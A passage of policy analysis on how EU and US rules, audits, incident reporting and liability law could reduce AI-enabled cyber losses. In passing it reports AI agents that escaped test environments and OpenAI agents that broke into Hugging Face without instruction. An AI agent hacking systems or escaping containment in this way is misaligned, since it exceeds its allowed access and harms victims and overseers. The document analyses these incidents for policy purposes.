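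A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties, and most of the relevant providers have signed it. Every signatory must assess the risk of cyber offence, along with risks from weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence here means help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model can provide this help by letting unskilled people attack or by making skilled attackers more destructive. Invoice fraud against small firms probably isn't sophisticated enough to count.

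Signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk and should release a model only if its risk stays within them. Two developers that test equally well could therefore release models with very different levels of risk.

Only the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information, get access to a model for evaluation, require safeguards, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million. If the company could save $200 million by skipping safeguards and saw a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine would be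 only $60 million, and the company would probably worry more about losing the European market.

The AI Office prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues", and by early December it had taken few steps beyond them. In the autumn it asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test models and how they monitor models after release. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

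It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do if the model gets out and affects the EU market.

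A forecaster can learn little from these cases about how the AI Office would treat a model that criminals misuse. For 2027, it seems reasonable to assume that the Act will work mainly through the dialogues and developers' wish to avoid a formal case. The forecast should include a separate, low probability of a forced withdrawal.

### American laws and bills

The newest state law is Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, describes it as closely aligned with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but the first to require a yearly outside audit. The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026. Anthropic has also shown lawmakers its own draft bill,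 which Politico obtained and published in October.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duty | Start date | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million of yearly revenue | Safety framework and incident reports | 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | 1 January 2027 | None |
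| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar to California | Adds a yearly outside audit | Incident reports from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by size | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Mostly a year or more after enactment | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model |
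| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with over $500 million of yearly AI revenue or $1 billion of yearly AI research spending | Testing, publication and review by registered evaluators | Not yet introduced | The Commerce Department must ask a federal judge |

(The coverage of Anthropic's bill comes from a framework the company published in June, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The start date for Illinois' incident reports comes from the technology vendor Carahsoft.)

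For hacking, the definition of risk matters more than the size thresholds. The Illinois law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so it excludes a gang that plans its own attacks and asks a model for exploits. The hacker who used AI agents to attack 1,200 websites with fewer than 100 characters of instructions might meet that condition, but the damage was far too small to qualify. The FRONTIER Act also covers assistance with a "cyber weapon" that isn't publicly available. That probably includes help with writing a worm, so the bill would cover a larger share of AI-driven losses than the Illinois law does.

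The audits also check different things. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements, including following its own safety framework, so a developer with a poor framework can pass. The FRONTIER Act requires a similar audit and adds a second check for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. These developers must hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. "Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass while adding a good deal to expected losses.

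The FRONTIER Act would also take effect slowly. If Congress enacted it on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late December to write the rules for licensing assessors. The yearly audits would be due by 1 July 2028. If the department licensed the first assessor in March 2028, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire one. A forecast for 2028 should therefore include almost no effect from these assessments. Emergency orders could have an effect sooner, because they don't depend on licensed assessors.

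According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could issue those orders provisionally for up to 45 days or in final form for up to 90 days. A final order could be renewed only on a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the penalty for a violation would be up to $10 million a day. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under Anthropic's draft, Commerce couldn't act without a judge and no other agency could suspend a model. In June, the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A forecaster should expect fewer such suspensions if the draft became law.

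Both federal proposals would override state laws on publication, outside audits and incident reporting, so a forecaster can't add their effects to those of the state laws. If the state laws would avoid 2% of AI-driven losses and a federal law that replaces them would avoid 5%, the gain is 3 percentage points. If the state duties ended on enactment and the federal ones began a year later, losses might rise slightly in between. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but net-negative as written because he thinks this problem outweighs its benefits.

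The bills are still changing. In November, Trahan was reworking hers to override only weaker state laws and require more incident reports, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Anthropic also promised to rewrite its bill's wording on state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

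A forecast question should describe the duties it covers, not just name H.R. 9925. The bill will expire if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, so a question that names only the bill could resolve as "no" even if the next Congress passes the same text. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for such rules in both parties but describes the timing as uncertain under a divided government.

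### How a test can reduce losses

A test reduces losses only if it finds the danger, somebody acts on the result, and the action works. Its effectiveness is therefore a product of three fractions:

**Effectiveness = chance that the test finds the danger × chance that somebody acts × share of covered losses that the action blocks**

If these are 80%, 75% and 50%, effectiveness is 30%. A perfect test would raise it to only 37.5%. If nobody acts, effectiveness is zero, however good the test is. (All the percentages are invented.)

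Developers already test their models, so a forecast should count only what a law adds to existing practice. If a developer would have acted on half of the dangerous results anyway, effectiveness without the law is 20%, and the law adds 10 percentage points.

A developer can strengthen safeguards, which lowers the number of attackers or their chance of success. Anthropic's tests of Mythos plausibly led to the strong safeguards on Fable, but no law required them, and nobody has published a count of the attacks the safeguards stopped.

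The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) again has access to major American models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, so it too can warn developers about weaknesses while there is still time to fix them. To credit AISI's evaluations with reducing losses, a forecaster would need to know what AISI found, what the developer changed as a result, and whether attackers then did worse. Access alone doesn't establish any of this, so any effect on losses that a forecast attributes to the evaluations is an assumption.

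A bad result can also delay a release, so that for a time fewer attackers have the model and they make fewer attempts with it. There is better evidence that developers or governments delay releases than that delay reduces losses. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, and the June suspension shows that a government can make a model unavailable within days, although the government used export controls, not an audit. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order would last 45 days. If 90% of users install a fix within two weeks to three months, as Halstead and Righetti think they do for widely used software, 45 days would protect organisations that install fixes quickly but not slower ones. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, which would be long enough to protect both, provided the fixes exist and open-weight models take more than 135 days to match the delayed model.

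Finally, defenders can learn from a test which flaws a model can exploit. Repairing those flaws lowers every attacker's chance of success. Two British pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, ITPro reports. That is good evidence that such models can help defenders, but it doesn't show how many attacks the schemes prevented. If attackers would have exploited 1% of the flaws at an average cost of £500,000, the schemes prevented £5 million in losses, or £50 million if attackers would have exploited 10%.

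The American proposals do less to get warnings to defenders than one might expect. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer reports incidents confidentially to an Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general can request the reports. Developers publish their audit reports but can remove details to protect cybersecurity. Publishing a list of unrepaired flaws would help criminals, but the companies that can repair those flaws still need to know about them.

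### What incident reports do to losses and to the count

A quick report can let other companies block an attack before it reaches them, or contain it sooner if it already has. For example, a campaign that breaks into 10 companies a day for 30 days would have 300 victims. Suppose the developer of the AI model the attackers used notices the campaign on day 5 and reports it on day 8, the latest a 72-hour deadline allows. If defenders then need four days to block the attack, it ends on day 12 with 120 victims.

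Shortening the deadline from 72 hours to 24 would save another 20 companies, while noticing the campaign five days sooner would save 50. If the developer noticed only on day 25, even an immediate report would save just 10. Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to believe that an incident has occurred, so the deadline doesn't speed up detection. According to ECO, EU Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

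Reporting duties also change the number of recorded attacks, which can mislead forecasters who rely on official counts. If a new law reduced true incidents from 100 to 80 a year but raised the share reported from 30% to 60%, recorded incidents would rise from 30 to 48.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Share reported | 30% | 60% | Doubled |
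| Recorded incidents | 30 | 48 | +60% |

The law works, but the official count rises by 60%. Someone who compared only the recorded numbers would conclude that it had failed.

A second source can help estimate the share of incidents that companies report. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, even though companies were reporting to it. If the press finds 20 incidents in a year and the regulator has reports of 12 of them, companies report about 60% of incidents. If the regulator has 48 reports in total, that implies about 80 incidents. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The method assumes that the press is as likely to find a reported incident as an unreported one. This is doubtful, because serious incidents are more likely both to make the news and to reach the regulator, so the estimated total will usually be too low.

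The number of reported incidents also depends on how the law defines an incident. In Illinois, most kinds count only if they cause death or bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a theft of model weights that hurts nobody isn't reportable. The federal FRONTIER Act covers any unauthorised access to weights and any loss of control of a model, whether or not it does harm. Moving from the Illinois definition to the federal one would raise the count even if developers behaved the same way. Neither definition covers an ordinary criminal who uses a model to hack a hundred shops, so the new counts will be of little use for estimating most AI-enabled crime.

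The reports will also contain little information about cost. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Illinois requires much the same. A forecaster could count such reports but would still need insurance claims or surveys to estimate severity. Official totals will also take time, since the first annual report would be due by 1 January 2028 under the FRONTIER Act and by 1 January 2029 in Illinois.

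ITPro reports that UK ministers are considering a wider approach, looking at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, alongside the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Near misses cause no loss, so they should be counted separately. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objects that the plan contains no timetable and no obligation on developers, and that the duty to report might fall only on victims, such as operators of essential services. Victims know what an attack cost them but often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, while a developer may see the misuse on its own servers but not the damage. A forecaster estimating AI-driven losses would want reports from both and a way to match them.

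### The billion-dollar trigger

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The disaster would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. The draft mirrors California's SB 53, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. SB 53, like the FRONTIER Act, counts damage from a single incident.

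A trigger of this kind is about the worst single attack and not about expected loss. Consider two invented models.

| | Model that helps small gangs | Model that helps to build a worm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5,000 intrusions a year | One worm, with a 1% chance each year |
| Cost of each attack | $400,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $2 billion | $15 million |
| Could it meet the trigger? | No | Possibly |

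The model that helps small gangs causes 133 times as much expected loss, but the government couldn't block it. A judge might treat one criminal's whole campaign as a single incident, but at $50,000 per victim, the campaign would have to hit more than 20,000 companies to pass $1 billion.

Even the worm might not qualify, because a judge could reasonably decide that a 1% chance in a year, or about 0.1% in any six weeks, isn't imminent. The type of damage could also matter, because the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law count "damage to, or loss of, property". Most of NotPetya's estimated $10 billion cost was lost profit among the customers of companies it hit. If a court decided that lost profit isn't property, a repeat of NotPetya, one of the costliest cyberattacks on record, might fall near or below the threshold.

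The trigger could still reduce ordinary losses indirectly. If small gangs used a model that could also build the worm, a judge who blocked it because of the worm would also take it away from the gangs. If half of the losses it caused didn't shift to other models, the order would prevent about $1 billion in losses a year, nearly all of it from small attacks. So the trigger's effect on ordinary losses depends on whether the models that common criminals use could also cause a catastrophe. That seems unlikely for cheap older models, which can write scam emails or attack badly defended websites but can't build a devastating worm.

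A high threshold is reasonable because almost any capable model will help some criminals, and a government that could block a model for that reason could block nearly all of them. Commerce could instead add up the yearly losses from all attacks that a model assists, but it would then have to convert test scores into losses. The experts and simulated experts who tried this for ransomware differed by more than a factor of ten. Account checks and monitoring may be better ways to reduce small attacks, because they don't require anyone to prove total losses and they leave the model available to everybody else.

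Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused over $1 billion in damage. This suggests that a forecaster should expect the government to use the power rarely, perhaps not at all in most years, though the trigger could still be met because it concerns future risk.

### Costs, weak audits and models outside the rules

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many in the industry want federal law to override state rules because of the cost of following different rules in different states. The audits themselves would probably cost little. If a continuing assessment cost $30 million a year, the total over three years would be $90 million, or 0.9% of the minimum AI spending that puts a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Duplicated work should be limited too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that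 the same four kinds of measure, including safety frameworks and risk assessment, recur in American and foreign rules, so a developer can reuse much of what it prepares.

A more serious worry is that the audits will be poor. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that the EU unit overseeing systemic-risk models is small and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. It cites a recommendation to increase the EU's staff for this work to at least 160 by 2030. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of an OpenAI proposal, whose measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessor organisations still have to be built. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Stanciuc quotes Bullock's warning that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

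The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. It requires assessors to be licensed, bars conflicts of interest, and makes the government revoke an assessor's licence if its methods become obsolete or if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe. Congress's auditors would also report each year on how independent the assessors are. These provisions give assessors a reason to be strict, but revoking a licence after a disaster doesn't undo the damage. For the first years of such a regime, a forecaster should assume that tests miss many dangerous models.

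Foreign and open-weight models are harder to cover. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold but below that of the FRONTIER Act and the state laws. Such a model may be good enough for attackers, since the autumn campaign against online shops appears to have used an inexpensive one from DeepSeek. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's framework sets its threshold at 10²⁵ but applies only to developers with high revenue or research spending, which would leave out small foreign developers. Even a developer that the rules do cover can't recall weights it has published. Supporters can reply that the worst attacks are likely to need the best models, which will mostly come from large companies for a while. That argument is good for the tail event but much weaker for phishing and simple intrusions, so the two need different coverage figures.

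Audits could also make people too confident. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A model that passes still has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, the chance is 14%, not much lower than the original 20%. A hospital that saw the clean report and delayed its own security work could end up worse off than with no audit. The FRONTIER Act would make assessors describe any limits on what they could examine, which should help officials who read the full report, but the hospital is more likely to hear only that the model passed.

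## Liability for AI-enabled intrusions

Testing and audit rules apply before an attack, while liability applies afterwards, when a court makes a person or company pay for the damage. The prospect of paying may lead them to prevent it. Officials do not have to judge in advance whether a model is dangerous, which is an advantage while tests are poor. But liability can deter only if victims can find out who was responsible, prove it and collect the money.

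### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The table lists the bill's terms as reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

| | Operators, who run an agent | Developers, who build one |
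|---|---|---|
| Conduct that creates liability | Running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| State of mind | They ran the agent knowingly | They knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Penalties | Those in the CFAA provisions that the bill extends to them | Criminal and civil liability |
| Court orders | Federal and state attorneys general can sue to block hacking offences | The same |

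Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time".

The standard for operators is puzzling because recklessness normally means knowingly taking a serious risk, and software has no state of mind that the law recognises. A court would have to decide whose recklessness counts. The standard for developers is closer to ordinary carelessness, because "had reason to know" covers a company that should have seen the danger but didn't. Hawley's own outline sounded narrower. It would make corporations liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A developer that honestly misjudged a risk might be liable under the "had reason to know" standard but not under Hawley's outline.

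Forecasts depend even more on whether the developer's duty covers criminals who misuse an agent, or only agents that hack when nobody asked them to. If unrequested hacking caused 2% of AI-driven losses (an invented share), a law limited to it could prevent at most 2% of those losses. A law that also covered deliberate misuse could apply to most losses that come through American developers' models. The reported wording, "reasonable safeguards against hacking", seems to cover both cases, but the senators' examples are mostly about agents out of control.

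The campaign against 1,200 websites would also test the definition of a developer. If the hacker did combine Anthropic's programming tool with a DeepSeek model, a court would have to decide which company built the agent. Victims would find it much easier to collect damages from Anthropic, which is American, than from DeepSeek.

Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham wrote on 1 October that they had (*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026), while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to (*US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Its prospects looked poor either way, because Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), and the bill faced the same January 2027 deadline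 as the FRONTIER Act.

### Present law and the other proposals

A criminal who sends an AI agent to break into a company is guilty of hacking under current law, but it is much less clear whether the agent's developer is liable.

Federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. That is hard to show for the breach of Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't use the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for such a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that only the first developer to have such an incident could plead ignorance. That argument seems stronger in a negligence suit, where the victim has to show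 that the harm was foreseeable. It seems weaker in a criminal case, because a developer can know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that one is about to enter a particular company's servers.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the published accounts of the incident would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but it is hard to apply under current law because a prosecutor can try to prove what an employee intended and can't do the same for an AI agent.

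Victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), though Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct. The CFAA also rules out civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. A company that says an AI developer built its model carelessly therefore can't sue under the CFAA on that ground, but it can still sue under state law for negligence or a defective product. Congress would need to settle how the Hawley–Murphy bill fits with this exclusion, because a missing safeguard looks very much like negligent design.

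AI developers already face lawsuits under state law. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. Such an order would work much like a mandatory audit of one company. Dickinson Wright reports that a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in a 2025 case about a chatbot. A forecast "without new liability law" should therefore assume that developers face some liability under existing law, and the estimated effect of a new law should include only what it would add.

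The House draft addresses victims more directly. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, who also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and would let them seek damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Covering third parties matters because the victim of an intrusion usually has no contract with the developer whose model the attacker used. The draft could change a good deal before anybody introduces it.

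Two earlier proposals would make developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay even if they had been careful. One is the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The other is Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, reports that the draft covers financial harm, which makes up most cyber losses. LaCasse describes an intermediate proposal from Ohm, which would let consumers sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by agents but limit strict liability to serious physical injury or death.

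### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's model has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution saves society $100 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. Assume for now that the developer can pay any damages and that victims can always prove the developer's role.

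Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $200 million a year in damages without the precaution. The precaution costs $50 million and cuts expected damages to $100 million, so the developer buys it and saves $50 million.

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would consider this $50 million precaution reasonable, the developer can avoid damages by taking it. The developer takes the precaution under this rule too, but victims bear the remaining $100 million of expected harm.

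A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it meets security standards written in advance. It works like a negligence rule, except that the developer doesn't have to guess what precautions a court will expect. The developer will take a precaution if the standards include it, but can otherwise skip it without paying for the harm that follows.

| | Precaution | Amount of risky activity | Added cost per user |
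|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Any that saves the developer more than it costs | Falls, because the developer pays for the remaining harm | $15 |
| Negligence | Those a court would call reasonable | Changes little once the developer is careful | $5 |
| Safe harbour | Those on the list | Changes little once the developer complies | $5 |

(The last column divides $150 million or $50 million among 10 million paying users, assuming that the developer passes on the whole cost and that the safe harbour lists the precaution.)

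A liability rule's effect on whether a developer sells a model can matter more than its effect on precaution. Suppose a model earns $80 million a year after the developer has paid for the precaution. The developer would keep selling it under negligence. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $100 million a year in damages, so it would withdraw the model to avoid a $20 million annual loss. Withdrawal benefits society if nobody else gains from the model. But if defenders and other users get $200 million a year of value beyond what they pay, withdrawal prevents $100 million of harm while eliminating $280 million of benefits, including the developer's $80 million. Developers don't collect most of the value of preventing attacks, so strict liability could make them too cautious about tools for defenders.

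Higher prices also lead some customers to switch to open-weight models. This does harm only when the customers are criminals, because the developer can no longer monitor their attacks.

A safe harbour goes out of date unless somebody revises it. A new measure costing $20 million might halve the remaining risk and so save $50 million a year. A strictly liable developer would buy it at once, while one with a safe harbour could wait until the measure appeared on the list. A law could instead protect developers whose models pass an outside audit, but an audit that missed dangerous models would then protect their developers from lawsuits too.

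The Hawley–Murphy bill, as reported, would create a negligence-type rule for developers, because reasonable safeguards would be a defence. It has no published list of safeguards that qualify, so developers would learn what counts as reasonable case by case.

### Limited assets and missing proof

Few developers could pay for a $10 billion disaster, and few victims could prove whose model caused it. Under strict liability, the developer's own saving from a precaution is:

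**Saving = fall in the yearly chance of harm × what the developer or its insurer can pay × chance that victims prove its role**

If the developer has only $3 billion, it can lose no more than that in a disaster, however much victims lose. The precaution then saves it an expected 1% × $3 billion = $30 million a year, so it declines to spend $50 million, although society would gain $100 million. A developer that can pay the full $10 billion makes the same choice if victims can prove its role in only 30% of cases, because 1% × $10 billion × 30% is also $30 million.

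| What the developer or insurer can pay | Chance of proof | Developer's saving | Buys the $50 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | $100 million | Yes |
| $3 billion | 100% | $30 million | No |
| $10 billion | 30% | $30 million | No |
| $3 billion | 30% | $9 million | No |
| $10 billion | 60% | $60 million | Yes |
| $3 billion | 60% | $18 million | No |

Compulsory insurance raises the damages a developer can cover from its own $3 billion to $10 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a full policy costs $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the discount is twice the cost of the precaution. But if the insurer can't check that the precaution is in place, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by taking it. An insured developer could then be less careful than an uninsured one, which would have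 its own $3 billion at stake.

Insurance doesn't help if victims often can't prove their claims. An insurer that expects to pay in only 30% of cases offers a discount of $30 million, which is too small to change the developer's decision. Lowering the burden of proof so that victims succeed in 60% of cases is enough for a solvent developer, but one with only $3 billion also needs insurance.

If the burden of proof is lowered, victims will also sometimes win against the wrong developer. Suppose another company's model has a 2% chance each year of causing a similar disaster, and courts would wrongly blame this developer in 20% of those cases. This developer would then expect to pay another $40 million a year, whatever precautions it took. That raises the price of access without making anyone safer. A duty to keep records of how customers use a model, and to show them to a court, would be better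 than a presumption of guilt, because good records can also clear a developer.

Suing an AI company would cost far more than a small victim typically loses. In the British survey behind GovAI's baseline, a firm's worst incident cost £8,260 on average. If a case costs $200,000, a hundred victims could bring it together for $2,000 each, provided they can find one another and show that the same model was involved. Suits by attorneys general avoid this problem, and so might suits by insurers that have already paid many of the claims.

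Negligence can give a developer a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, even if the developer can't cover the full damages or is hard to link to the attack. A developer that skips a required precaution is liable for the whole 2% risk, and one that takes it is liable for none. For the developer with $3 billion, taking the precaution therefore saves 2% × $3 billion = $60 million, which is enough to justify it. The solvent developer with a 30% chance of being proved responsible also saves $60 million. But this depends on courts knowing which precautions are reasonable. If victims must also prove that the missing precaution would have stopped their particular attack, either developer again saves only $30 million.

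The proposed laws offer two other ways to deal with companies that can't pay full damages. Blackburn's draft would impose joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any company that contributed to the harm. The AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask a court to drop it from a case only if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Both give deployers a reason to avoid developers who couldn't pay. Prison, which Murphy emphasises, doesn't depend on a defendant's assets, but prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is harder than proving a civil case.

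### What insurers can and can't enforce

An insurer with money at risk has good reason to inspect a developer. It can charge more for weak safeguards, require an outside audit as a condition of cover, or refuse to insure a model. If the law requires insurance, a refusal keeps the model off the market without a regulator's decision. But insurers need to measure a risk to price it. Most don't yet record AI's part in a claim, and the best attempt to turn test scores into losses produced estimates that differed by more than a factor of ten. Early premiums would probably reflect a developer's size and reputation more than its precautions, so they would do little to reward extra safeguards.

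Exclusions weaken the incentive too. Cyber policies often exclude war, and insurers and policyholders may dispute whether that exclusion applies to an attack like NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine. Suppose the developer with $3 billion buys a $10 billion policy, but three quarters of the risk comes from attacks that the policy excludes. The $50 million precaution now saves the developer $25 million on the insured part of the risk and $22.5 million on the rest, a total of $47.5 million, which is slightly less than it costs. A law that requires insurance therefore has to specify which attacks the policy must cover.

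Losses are hardest to insure when they hit everyone at once. For example, an insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million, would expect $100 million in claims a year. If the clients suffer attacks independently, claims will almost never exceed $200 million, and the insurer can manage with modest reserves. If they all run the same software and a single flaw exposes them together, expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion in one year out of a hundred.

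The insurer has to keep that money available. If holding it costs 5% a year, the insurer needs to charge about $600 million in total, six times the expected claims. A developer's insurer has the same problem, because one model serves customers everywhere. In the earlier example, the added cost per user would rise from $15 to about $65 a year, including the $50 million precaution. Insurers can share the risk with reinsurers, which also cover unrelated disasters such as hurricanes, so the real premium would be lower. Still, a single $10 billion loss would be about 60% of the $16.6 billion that GlobalData expects cyber insurers worldwide to collect in premiums in 2026.

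Governments sometimes cover the part of a risk that insurers won't. If the state covered everything above $3 billion at no charge, the developer would again save only $30 million by taking the precaution, so it would decline. To change that decision, the state would have to charge for its coverage and charge careful developers less.

### Is advanced AI ultrahazardous?

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities they consider ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous. Blasting with dynamite is a standard example, because debris can land in the wrong place however careful the crew is. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in the same group. On this argument, models are getting better at exploiting software flaws, and safeguards on such complicated systems will always be imperfect, so a serious risk remains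 even when everybody takes reasonable care. Strict liability would make developers pay for the resulting harm instead of leaving the losses with the people harmed. Judges and juries would also not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

Porcaro's proposal would cover more than developers. It would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so a victim could collect from the host when the hacker has disappeared.

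His main example is less convincing. He calls the OpenAI incident a perfect case for strict liability, but he also says OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If more care would have prevented the break-ins, an ordinary negligence claim could cover them. An intrusion that happened despite excellent safeguards would be the best case for strict liability.

Porcaro also concedes that courts developed this doctrine for injuries and damaged property, whereas most intrusions cause financial loss or expose data. He thinks it might cover attacks with physical effects, and that state legislatures could extend it further. Courts also tend to consider whether an activity is in common use. Hundreds of millions of people use language models for ordinary work, so it is hard to call that use abnormally dangerous. The argument is much stronger for the very few companies that train models on hacking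 and let them run for days.

Developers answer that other people choose what to do with their products. At a conference in New York in December 2026, Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, compared the question of developers' liability to whether computer makers should pay when somebody uses their devices to cause harm. The comparison works fairly well for open-weight models, which the developer can no longer see or control. It is weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer, unlike a computer maker, can watch for misuse and close accounts. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI responded to the California suit by saying that it had published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards. These arguments about reasonable care could help against a negligence claim, but strict liability does not require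 fault.

Companies that hold data disagree about who should be liable for attacks. Steve Cahillane, chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz, wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" for those who create AI models, though he wasn't sure who should pay. Carol Tomé, who runs the delivery company UPS, said she would feel very responsible if something happened to her company's 70 petabytes of data, and that the answer had to depend on the situation.

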